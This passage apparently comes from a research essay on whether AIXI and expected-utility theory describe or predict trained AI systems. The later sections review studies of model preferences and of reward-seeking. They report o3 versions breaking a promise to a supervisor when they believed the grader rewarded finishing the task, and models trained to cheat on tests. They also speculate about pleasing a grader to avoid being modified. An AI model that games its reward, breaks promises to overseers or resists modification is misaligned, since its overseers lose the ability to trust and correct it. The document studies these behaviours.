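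The defender thought a theory with some striking successes and some failures was still informative, and that its warnings about AI deserved attention. The critic did not object to people using the theory to forecast the psychology of AI systems if they thought its record was good enough. If the record was bad, he thought they should look for a better theory or make do with intuitions. He also pointed out that the forecast of human extinction relies on a "bucket of other premises" besides the theory. Economists rely on extra premises too. To predict how a firm will respond to rising costs, they assume it wants profit. They can check that assumption against how firms have behaved, but nobody has a comparable record for the goals of advanced AI systems.

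## Do results about AIXI carry over to finite agents?

Anyone who holds the limiting-case reading of AIXI has to say what grows, which could be the data an agent has seen, its computing power or the range of hypotheses it considers. AIXI has infinite computing power and considers every computable environment from the start, but it begins with no data. So "in the limit" can refer to AIXI as the endpoint for weaker agents, or to AIXI itself after it has run for a very long time. Theorists have proved different results about the two, and Norton's example of long capsules and ellipsoids gives a reason to check each property separately.

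### Prediction

The limit behaves best for prediction. For a computable process that takes 1,000 bits to specify, Solomonoff's bound keeps his predictor's total expected squared error below about 347, however long the string gets. (Strictly, there is also a constant that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.)

Hutter gives a short proof for the deterministic case. Suppose the source always produces the same endless string, and the shortest program for it has 1,000 bits. The prior then gives any opening stretch of the string a probability of at least 2<sup>−1000</sup>. This probability is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each correct bit. Each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most 1,000 times in the whole string.

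The argument requires only a weighted list of hypotheses that includes the true one, not infinite computing power. In general, the bound grows with the logarithm of one over the true hypothesis's initial weight, as Meulemans and colleagues note. If a predictor starts with a million equally likely hypotheses, its total is at most half the natural logarithm of a million, or about 7. An ordinary computer could run this predictor if the hypotheses were simple enough. Finite predictors therefore have the same kind of guarantee as the infinite one, if the true hypothesis is on their list.

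The bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. For deterministic sequences, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that the error at step *t* is below 1/*t* at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. But the exceptions can come late, so we can't name a step after which the predictor makes no large errors. For example, a source that prints a billion zeros and then only ones has a short program, and after the billionth zero the predictor will be very confident that the next digit is also zero.

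Trained networks are even further from AIXI, because they don't keep a list of hypotheses and reweight it. Meulemans and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that the usual training method can approximate Bayesian inference, but they consider it an open problem to train networks that reliably predict like a Bayesian reasoner that favors simpler hypotheses.

### Why acting is harder

Good predictions are enough for good decisions as long as the decisions don't affect what happens next. Hutter bounds the losses of someone who bets on a sequence without influencing it. Suppose the source takes 1,000 bits to specify, and a bettor who knew the true probabilities would lose a million bets. A bettor who relied on Solomonoff's predictor would expect to lose at most about 54,000 more, or roughly 5%.

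No such guarantee holds once the agent's actions determine what it sees. One of Hutter's examples works like a combination lock, where only one output is correct. If the combination has 20 bits, there are about a million possibilities. A predictor that watches someone enter the combination sees each correct bit regardless of its own guess, so its total squared error is at most about 7. An agent that has to open the lock learns from a wrong guess only that this guess was wrong, so it may need about a million tries. For any agent, including AIXI, the worst case for a 1,000-bit combination is about 10<sup>301</sup> tries.

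AIXI keeps part of the guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that it learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't, and it needs to know about both to choose well.

### Cutting AIXI down to size

Hutter's first idea for a computable version was to average over only the short, fast environment programs. He rejected it because the resulting agent would be sure to beat only agents that plan by brute force. In chess, for example, a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time is very weak. AIXI*tl* searches through possible agents instead:

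1. It goes through all proofs up to a set length, looking for programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward.
2. It keeps the programs that are at most *l* bits long, and cuts off any that take more than *t* steps in a cycle.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs, each of which outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

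AIXI*tl* is so slow because of the number of programs in the third step. When *l* is 100, one decision could take nearly three million times the age of the universe, even if each program took only a millionth of a second. The initial search for proofs would take much longer.

Hutter proved that AIXI*tl*'s reward estimates are at least as high as those of any program that stays within the length and time limits and has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its reward. This result doesn't cover programs that act well but lack such a proof, so AIXI*tl* might do worse than they do. Hutter also showed that, given enough time, provable estimates can get as close as we like to the reward AIXI would expect. He wrote only that he expected AIXI*tl*'s behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense".

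Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no computer program can produce guesses that always eventually settle on AIXI's action. But a program can settle on actions whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best. Ties are part of the difficulty. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.7. A program's estimates for both can approach 0.7 while the higher estimate keeps switching between them, so a program that picks the action with the higher estimate never settles on one.

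Computable agents can also get as close as we like to AIXI's score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter's proof uses an agent that follows a table of AIXI's first moves and then makes arbitrary ones. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the first 459 steps carry more than 99% of the weight. A table covering those steps needs more than 10<sup>138</sup> entries, even if the environment has only two possible responses at each step. Nobody could write out this table, but the proof only requires that it exist. The agent has no predictor or planner, and after step 459 its actions have nothing to do with reward, so an agent can approach AIXI's score without resembling AIXI in any other way.

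*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presented the first approximation of AIXI that a computer could feasibly run, MC-AIXI-CTW, which is the agent that learned Pac-Man. It replaces Solomonoff's predictor with context tree weighting, which predicts the next bit from a fixed number of recent bits and averages over many ways of using them. It also replaces AIXI's exhaustive planner with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

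The games show that AIXI's combination of learning by weighted averages and planning ahead can work on a real computer, but not that such agents approach AIXI as they get more resources. With more samples, the planner should get closer to the best plan for its model, and with a longer memory, the predictor covers more environments. But suppose an environment sends a signal at every prime-numbered step. A short program can do this, so AIXI would learn the pattern. The gaps between primes get longer without limit, so no fixed number of recent bits is always enough to tell when the next signal is due. So as their memories get longer, these agents approach something narrower than AIXI.

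### Beliefs that experience never corrects

Even a perfect approximation of AIXI might not be worth having. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can behave very badly for its whole lifetime if it starts with the wrong prior.

Suppose an agent follows a routine that yields a reward of 0.5 per step. Deviating would yield 1 per step, but the agent's prior assigns probability 0.99 to the hypothesis that any deviation leads to zero reward forever, and 0.01 to the truth.

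| | Punishment hypothesis (0.99) | True hypothesis (0.01) | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the routine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deviate | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

The agent follows the routine. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.5 for this, so receiving that reward gives the agent no reason to change the hypotheses' probabilities. After a million steps, the punishment hypothesis still has a probability of 0.99, so the agent keeps following the routine. It would deviate only if the routine's reward were less than 0.01.

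Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They proved that one exists for every computable routine whose expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. The prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, so an agent that uses it is still an AIXI agent. To construct such a prior, one only needs a universal Turing machine on which the program for the punishment hypothesis is very short.

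In this example, the other programs need to be only about 7 bits longer than on an ordinary machine. Seven extra bits would add at most 2.4 to the bound on a predictor's total error, but they make this agent lose half its possible reward forever. A predictor receives the same data whatever it believes, so the data eventually outweigh a bad prior. But an agent partly chooses its data, so it may never collect the data needed to correct its prior.

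The failure can occur even when the agent's actions have no effect on the world. Suppose an agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick to a rule that gets only a third of the bits right, even though flipping a coin would get half of them right. An agent that looks just one step ahead avoids this failure because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choice.

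Leike and Hutter point out that the problem affects Bayesian agents in general if their priors can be arbitrary. Infinite computing power doesn't cause it, so it carries over to finite agents more easily than AIXI's virtues do. Leike and Hutter also mention an important exception. In certain simple environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, a Bayesian agent that gives enough weight to the distant future does learn to act optimally.

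One remedy is to make the agent explore more. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example, each pick has a 1% chance of being the true hypothesis, so the agent will eventually deviate and learn that deviating earns more reward. Leike proved that the expected reward of an agent using Thompson sampling approaches that of the best policy.

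But if the punishment were real, the agent would eventually trigger it. The agent would still meet the theorem's standard of success, because once it can no longer affect its reward, every action is equally good. Leike and Hutter make a similar complaint about another exploring agent, which has to take actions it already knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

### Agents outside their own hypotheses

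AIXI considers every computable environment but isn't computable itself. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) explains that if it were, an environment could run a copy of AIXI to compute its predictions and then do something else. This would contradict AIXI's supposed ability to learn to predict every computable environment. An environment containing a second AIXI therefore isn't among the first one's hypotheses, and the guarantees about learning don't apply to it.

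A prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives the true environment some positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues explain why we can't just add the missing hypothesis. If we add agent A's policy to agent B's list of hypotheses, B's best policy may change to one that isn't on A's list. Adding that policy to A's list may then change A's best policy, and so on.

AIXI*tl* has the same problem. It considers programs that take up to *t* steps, but takes about *t* × 2<sup>l</sup> steps itself, so each of two copies is too slow to be among the programs the other considers. Raising *t* doesn't help, because it slows the agents down by the same factor. In this respect, finite agents resemble AIXI at every level of computing power.

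A reflective oracle, the hypothetical device in Wyeth's modified agent, solves the problem for idealized agents. It answers questions such as "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than *p*?", even when the machine can consult the oracle too. Such a machine could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random when the probability is exactly *p*. If it answers "yes" half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 1/2 and either answer is allowed.

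*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that a Bayesian agent with a reflective oracle belongs to its own class of hypotheses. The proof also covers environments with other equally powerful agents. Leike's thesis adds that agents using Thompson sampling over such a class approach a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could gain much by changing its policy alone.

A reflective oracle is in one way closer to a real computer than AIXI is, though it sounds less realistic. A program can produce a series of guesses that converges to a reflective oracle, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves this for machines with any finite set of outputs. Wyeth and Hutter therefore think that AIXI with a reflective oracle is an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency, and that it suggests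 a way to approximate AIXI. But they call its unlimited computation a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would handle improving itself.

Their own negative result, that a version of AIXI may never learn that an environment copies its actions, applies only if the sequence of actions is uncomputable. No ordinary deterministic program could produce such a sequence, so this failure is specific to the ideal agent and we can infer little from it about finite ones. A finite agent may instead fail because its actions are too complex for its own limited hypotheses.

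Meulemans and colleagues go further in putting the agent inside its world by making each of its hypotheses a whole universe that includes the agent. To keep such an agent within its own class of hypotheses, they devised the reflective universal inductor, an oracle for Solomonoff-style predictions about machines that can consult the same oracle. They proved that such an oracle exists, but all the agents must share one prior, and each can look only a limited number of steps ahead.

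They also found that the result depends on how the agents approach the limit. If an agent looks further and further ahead and calculates more and more accurately as time passes, its behaviour approaches the best response to its own beliefs. If it always looks the same number of steps ahead, however large that number is, it may never settle on that best response. For some choice of universal machine, there is a computable environment where this happens even though the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. This counterexample disproved a conjecture about Self-AIXI, an earlier variant that predicts its own actions and plans one step ahead. It is also an example of the path dependence that Wyeth warned about.

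Embedding the agent doesn't eliminate dogmatic beliefs and could make them worse. An embedded agent treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in. It might consider it highly probable that agents that abandon the routine live in universes with little reward. It would then stick to the routine even if it didn't expect to be punished for leaving it.

### What carries over, and to whom

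| Property | What grows | Do finite agents approach AIXI? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | Data | Yes, if they are Bayesian and the true source is among their hypotheses. For trained networks, this is an open problem. |
| Expected reward, judged by AIXI's prior | Computing power | Some do, but the known methods are far too slow, and the agents needn't resemble AIXI. |
| Choice of action | Computing power | Not always, because the lead between equally good actions may keep changing. |
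| Learning the best policy | Data | AIXI itself can fail, and so can finite Bayesian agents. |
| Predicting equally powerful agents | Computing power | AIXI and AIXI*tl* both lack the necessary hypotheses. Idealized agents with a suitable oracle have them. |

None of these theorems proves that more capable systems come to pursue a single goal consistently, the property that matters most for Wyeth's predictions about superintelligence. An agent derived from AIXI's formula pursues reward as AIXI does, but a system that comes closer to AIXI's score in another way might not, as the table of 459 moves shows.

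Leike and Hutter's theorem about dogmatic priors supports both a critic and a defender of the limiting-case reading. They write that AIXI "may still serve as a gold standard for AI" but is "a relative theory" that depends on the choice of universal machine. A critic can argue that there is no single agent for others to approach, because two AIXIs with different machines may behave differently forever. Which agent counts as most intelligent also depends on the machine, since on some machines an agent that does nothing gets nearly the top score. Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so Pareto optimality doesn't set AIXI apart from any other agent.

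Genewein and colleagues, writing in 2026, know that AIXI can't represent itself as part of its environment, and cite work by Meulemans and colleagues as a remedy, but still call the AIXI framework "today's best understanding of machine (super) intelligence in the limit". A defender can add that dogmatic priors require contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter agree are unnatural. The theorem might even count in the theory's favour, because it identifies a danger for Bayesian agents of any size.

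The defender is right about the danger, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One proposal was to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable ranking exists. Requiring a machine to be similar to some standard machine leaves open which standard to choose. Someone who uses AIXI as a standard of good choice can leave the prior open and ask only what follows from it, but using AIXI to forecast where real systems are heading requires finding out what their training has given them in place of a prior.

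## What evidence from trained AI systems bears on each reading?

Researchers cannot learn from a theorem what training has given a language model in place of AIXI's prior, so they have to test trained systems. A result can matter a great deal on one reading and not at all on another. For example, if a model answers a hard question differently every time, its inconsistency is a reason to doubt that it already behaves like an expected-utility agent. The inconsistency does not settle whether larger models will come closer, and it has no bearing on whether the model ought to be more consistent.

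### Predicting new choices from old ones

Someone who reads the expected-utility agent as an approximate description needs a utility function that predicts choices beyond those used to construct it. Fitting a system's past behaviour is not enough, since we can invent a utility function that fits even a robot that only twitches. The function should also keep working when the task changes, or fail in ways that researchers can correct. Whether the system calculates utilities internally is irrelevant, because the claim is only about its choices.

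In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model which of two it preferred, "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options because models don't always give the same answer twice.

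They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. To allow for the variation, they gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities, with an average μ and a variance σ², instead of a single number. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

$$p_{xy}=\Phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here *d* is the gap between the two averages, scaled by how much the utilities vary, and Φ converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* have averages of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose *x* over *y* 84% of the time, and likewise *y* over *z*. The same numbers imply that it will choose *x* over *z* about 98% of the time, which researchers can check against answers they left out of the fit.

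These predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one in the pizza example, whereas random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves. For instance, the value they gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average of the values they gave to individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's estimated chances.

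One utility function describes the larger models' answers to these questions fairly well, but it describes their answers to other questions less well. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is much better than guessing, but it leaves many choices unexplained. In another test, the fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. Before using the fitted function to predict what the model would do as a hospital scheduler, for example, we would need to test it on that kind of decision.

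The method also can't detect the preferential gaps that Thornley described. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" will produce an answer even if it has no preference. If it always answers "A", it will pick each option half the time once the order is swapped, and so look exactly indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but a better test would be to improve one option slightly. If a model is split evenly between the egg and the album, adding a dollar to the egg should make it choose the egg if it is indifferent, but might not if it has a gap.

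All these models date from early 2025 or before, and much more capable ones have replaced them. The study is therefore better evidence that the approximate-description reading can pass a serious test than that it is true of current systems.

### Trends in consistency

On the limiting-case reading, how a property changes as systems grow matters more than its present level. A flat or reversed trend counts against this reading, at least for the property and kind of growth that researchers measured, but a poor result for today's best model doesn't refute it.

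Most of the trends in *Utility Engineering* favour this reading, but *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 study by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, seems to count against it. They asked whether highly capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split models' errors into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the random part.

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's average squared error that is random rather than systematic. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that answers 13 every time has an average squared error of 9, all of it systematic. A model that alternates between 7 and 13 has the same average squared error, but all of it is random because its answers average 10.

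Researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge and software repairs, and each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, those longer than the median had a larger random share of errors than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate.

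Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. The random share of their errors fell on easy questions but rose on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. With increasing network size, systematic error fell faster than random error.

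A growing random share doesn't mean that a model is behaving more randomly. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Systematic error | Random error | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Larger model | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 43% |

The larger model has less error of both kinds. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, gives a more extreme example of a hypothetical model whose random error is tiny and whose systematic error is a thousand times smaller. The measure would rate this model as highly incoherent because almost all of its mistakes would be random, even though it would hardly make any. The same measure would rate a rock as perfectly coherent, because a rock has no random error.

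RobertM also objects to treating systematic error as evidence of a wrong goal. The smallest networks missed the bottom of the bowl because they weren't capable enough to reach it, not because they had a different goal. A coauthor of the paper replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name for what they measured, and agreed that some of their writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. But Sohl-Dickstein, another coauthor, expects measured trends in these kinds of error to be a better guide than thought experiments to how superintelligent systems will fail.

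That may be right, but only if researchers measure the property they want to predict. Wyeth's forecasts from AIXI depend on an agent pursuing one goal across many situations, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared repeated answers to the same question. Their results don't contradict his forecasts, because a model could rank outcomes the same way every day and still give a different answer each time to a physics problem it can't solve. One commenter on RobertM's post drew a similar distinction for organizations. Google probably coordinates its parts less efficiently than it did with ten employees, yet it can combine far more work into a single project.

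Other critics questioned what causes the trend with reasoning length. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one, so the trend might come from the questions rather than the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the random share combines failures with different causes. If so, one kind of failure could be getting rarer while another gets more common.

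The result also depends on what we count as the system. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups, doubling the group size halved the random error and left the systematic error unchanged. A group of 32 copies is therefore closer to a consistent agent than a single copy is, without any change to the model. But averaging rarely helps an agent that can't undo its actions in the world.

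Hägele and colleagues also describe a case in which systematic error would come to dominate. If developers reward the wrong thing, better training removes the other errors but leaves the one the developers built in. A very capable model would then reliably do what earned reward instead of what its developers wanted, which would make it much closer to AIXI.

### Acting on beliefs about reward

AIXI plans to get reward, but Wyeth noted that a trained system may simply repeat behaviour that earned reward before. These two kinds of system are hard to tell apart when the rewarded behaviour is also the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training.

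Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a Python loop and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If a copy writes loops the way it believes the grader likes, even though it believes users dislike that style, it is following the grader.

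The documents had to describe two authorities who wanted different things. In early trials with documents about a single authority, models inferred that the others would want the same thing, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please. They checked the final method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every test, though the model trained to please users sometimes still leaned slightly towards the grader.

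Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions followed the grader more, on average, across 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed much less across versions when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and European law, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

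The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

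This is the best evidence so far that more reinforcement learning can make a trained system's actions depend more on its beliefs about reward, and so make it more like AIXI in that respect. But with only four versions from one run, we can't tell where the trend ends. The trend was clear on short Python tasks and on the task with the promise, but mixed on two other sets of tasks. The test also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake, as AIXI does, from one that pleases its grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself, because the two would behave alike until nobody was grading them.

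The trend may not appear in every training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. This was one course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the result for o3, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the same effect.

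A theory of training might explain why runs differ. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains in 100 environments, each with its own trick for scoring well. Each trick helps in only 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards helps throughout.

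*Physics of RL* makes the same argument with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability requires multiplying the variety of training by roughly the same factor. On the hypothetical-pattern reading, this shows how reward-seeking could arise. To make it a forecast, researchers would have to measure how varied real training is and how often a model considers its grader beforehand. They could then check whether reward-seekers emerge in the runs the theory predicts.

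### Adding and removing a factor

A minimal model is a claim about causes, so the best test is to vary the supposed cause and hold everything else fixed. In an earlier example, the agent tried action R, which would probably give less reward than the safe action L, because it could use the result in the next cycle. Researchers could give trained systems the same game and vary the two supposed causes of exploration: uncertainty about R's reward and the chance to use what they learn.

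| | One cycle left | Two cycles left |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't know what R pays | Chooses L | Tries R first |
| Agent knows that R pays 0 | Chooses L | Chooses L |

Strevens's version of the reading predicts this pattern for any system to which the explanation applies. If a system also tries R with one cycle left, or when it already knows that R gives no reward, something else is making it explore, perhaps a habit from training. The researchers should repeat the game with different wording, network designs and training methods. On Batterman and Rice's version, these changes shouldn't matter, and the explanation would have to include why they don't. On either version, it doesn't matter that a network has no list of programs and can't search every possible future, because the model doesn't use those features of AIXI to explain exploring.

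Højmark and colleagues ran a comparison close to this one, but varied a different factor. They compared two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, each with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests to get more reward. They measured how far each one's coding style shifted towards what it believed the grader wanted. The shift rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

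The added training had the same kind of effect on two models from different developers, as we would expect on a minimal-model reading. But the effect was four times as large in one as in the other, so its size depends heavily on the details. Training a model to cheat also changes many things about it at once, and we can't tell from the comparison which change made it attend to the grader.

Experiments on a network's internal activity can be more selective. Højmark and colleagues cite one in which Anthropic identified activity in its model Claude Fable 5 that represented the grader. When researchers suppressed this activity, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This suggests that representing the grader helped cause the behaviour, as Strevens's account requires. To support Batterman and Rice's account, researchers would have to show that very different networks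 respond in the same way.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) isolates a single factor most cleanly, but it concerns the training process, not an ideal agent. It starts with a policy simple enough that a table can list the probability of every action. Every run used the same rewards. The runs differed only in how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with the qualities that earned reward. The trait itself never affected the reward, but it still spread when it tended to accompany good actions and became rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones.

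The result follows the Price equation, which George Price devised to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. Suppose half of a model's answers contain an apology, and training rewards careful work, which apologies happen to accompany. Training therefore makes answers with an apology 1.2 times as likely and the rest 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1 and the average success is 1, so the share of answers with an apology rises from 50% to 60%, even though nobody rewarded apologies. The researchers then tested the equation on small language models.

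The equation could give theorists of agents something like the argument Batterman and Rice ask for. It holds whatever the trait is and however the system produces it, so it explains why those details needn't affect the direction of selection. But it doesn't predict which traits will correlate with reward, so researchers still have to examine the training to find out.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several idealized kinds of AI system, such as reward-seekers, whose motivations training would strongly favour. The post doesn't predict that real systems will fit these kinds neatly, but claims that much of its analysis would change little if they didn't. This is close to a minimal-model reading. Researchers could test the claim by building systems with mixed motivations and checking whether the conclusions still hold.

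### Measuring a system against a standard

Even if every trained system had preferences that go in circles, expected utility could still be the correct standard. The case for or against it rests mostly on arguments, such as Gustafsson's that a rational agent's preferences must be complete.

Experiments can matter indirectly when an argument for the standard has a factual premise. For example, someone might argue that agents should have complete preferences because agents with incomplete preferences do worse in practice. Researchers could train some agents to follow Thornley's rule of never taking anything worse than an option they have turned down, and compare their results with those of agents that have complete preferences. If both did equally well across a wide range of tasks, that argument would fail, though there might be other arguments for the standard.

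The standard also affects what counts as an error. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to choose each move at random, with equal probability. As one critic of *The Hot Mess of AI* pointed out, a perfect player of such a game would look highly incoherent to anyone who expected the same move every time. Hägele and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks with a definite target, but many decisions people want to leave to AI systems don't have one.

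A forecast that AI systems will meet the standard also depends on how strongly training pushes them towards it, which Grace left open. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework might help measure this pressure. Researchers could treat "pays to go in circles" as a trait and measure how quickly different kinds of training remove it. If training that rewards only final results removes it quickly, but training that also rewards each step doesn't, a forecast would have to specify how developers train their systems.

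Even measuring how far a system falls short of the standard can be difficult, because we first have to identify its preferences. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, describes a diner who finds eggplant slightly more appealing than Xi'an noodles. When the diner notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, she switches from the eggplant to the Xi'an noodles. Psychologists have found in many experiments that adding an option people don't choose can reverse their choice between two others.

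Aronowitz compares two explanations, which she adapts from earlier work so that they use the same mathematics. On the structural account, the diner has a fixed ranking of dishes but can consult it only through noisy samples, as if she had to guess her own tastes. If she notices that Xi'an noodles are clearly better than Lanzhou noodles, that is a hint that she likes Xi'an noodles a lot. On the dispositional account, there is no hidden ranking, and her preferences are her tendency to produce such samples, just as balls falling through a board of evenly spaced pegs pile up in a bell curve even though the board doesn't contain a picture of one.

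The two accounts differ on how the diner is rational. On the structural account, her preferences are consistent, but her choices don't always reflect them. On the dispositional account, her choices always reflect her preferences, but these vary with the menu. Both accounts predict the same choices in every situation, so more behavioural data can't decide between them. Aronowitz argues that decision theory can't either, because it doesn't specify what an ideal agent's inner parts are like. Brain data would help only if we already knew what counts as a representation of a preference. Simplicity favours the structural account when someone is almost perfectly consistent and the dispositional account when she is extremely erratic, but most people are somewhere in between.

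Mazeika and colleagues' bell curves raise the same problem. The average of a curve could be the model's real preference, which noise sometimes hides, or the whole curve could be the preference. They also trained simple programs to read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and these worked better on larger models. The network therefore contains the information, but Aronowitz's argument implies that finding it there isn't enough to show that it is the model's preference. So when a model names a painting that isn't at the top of its fitted ranking, we can't tell from its answer alone whether it chose badly or the ranking misstates the model's preferences.

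Aronowitz thinks the solution requires new standards for imperfect agents, such as standards of efficiency and partial consistency. The choice between the accounts matters to anyone who wants to claim that the model is irrational, or that correcting its mistakes would reveal a consistent underlying goal, though it may not matter to a researcher who only wants to predict the model's next answer.

### A departure that gets more regular

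Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different amount 1 to 60 months later, and used the answers to estimate how much less each model values delayed money. An agent that discounts exponentially reduces the value by the same percentage for each month of delay. Adding a year to both options then reduces their values by the same factor, so it never changes which one the agent prefers. An agent that discounts hyperbolically reduces the value by a large percentage for each of the first few months and by less for later ones. People tend to discount hyperbolically, and a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely.

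As an illustration, suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1*n* when it has to wait *n* months.

| Choice | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,200 three months later | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now or $1,200 in 3 months | 1,000 | 923 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 in 12 months or $1,200 in 15 months | 455 | 480 | $1,200 |

Today the agent would pay a little to have the $1,200 in 15 months instead of the $1,000 in 12. If it still discounts the same way a year from now, it will pay again to switch back. No single utility function fits its choices on both dates. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test for such a reversal, because one of their options was always available immediately, but a model would reverse its choice if it applied the same discount curve whenever it chose.

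The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones, while the exponential curve fitted them worse. On the approximate-description reading, this is encouraging because the departure from the ideal follows a simple formula. Researchers can add that formula to the idealized model as a correction, much as physicists add friction, and the correction works better for larger models. On the limiting-case reading, the same trend is discouraging because larger models are, in this respect, further from an agent whose preferences stay the same over time.
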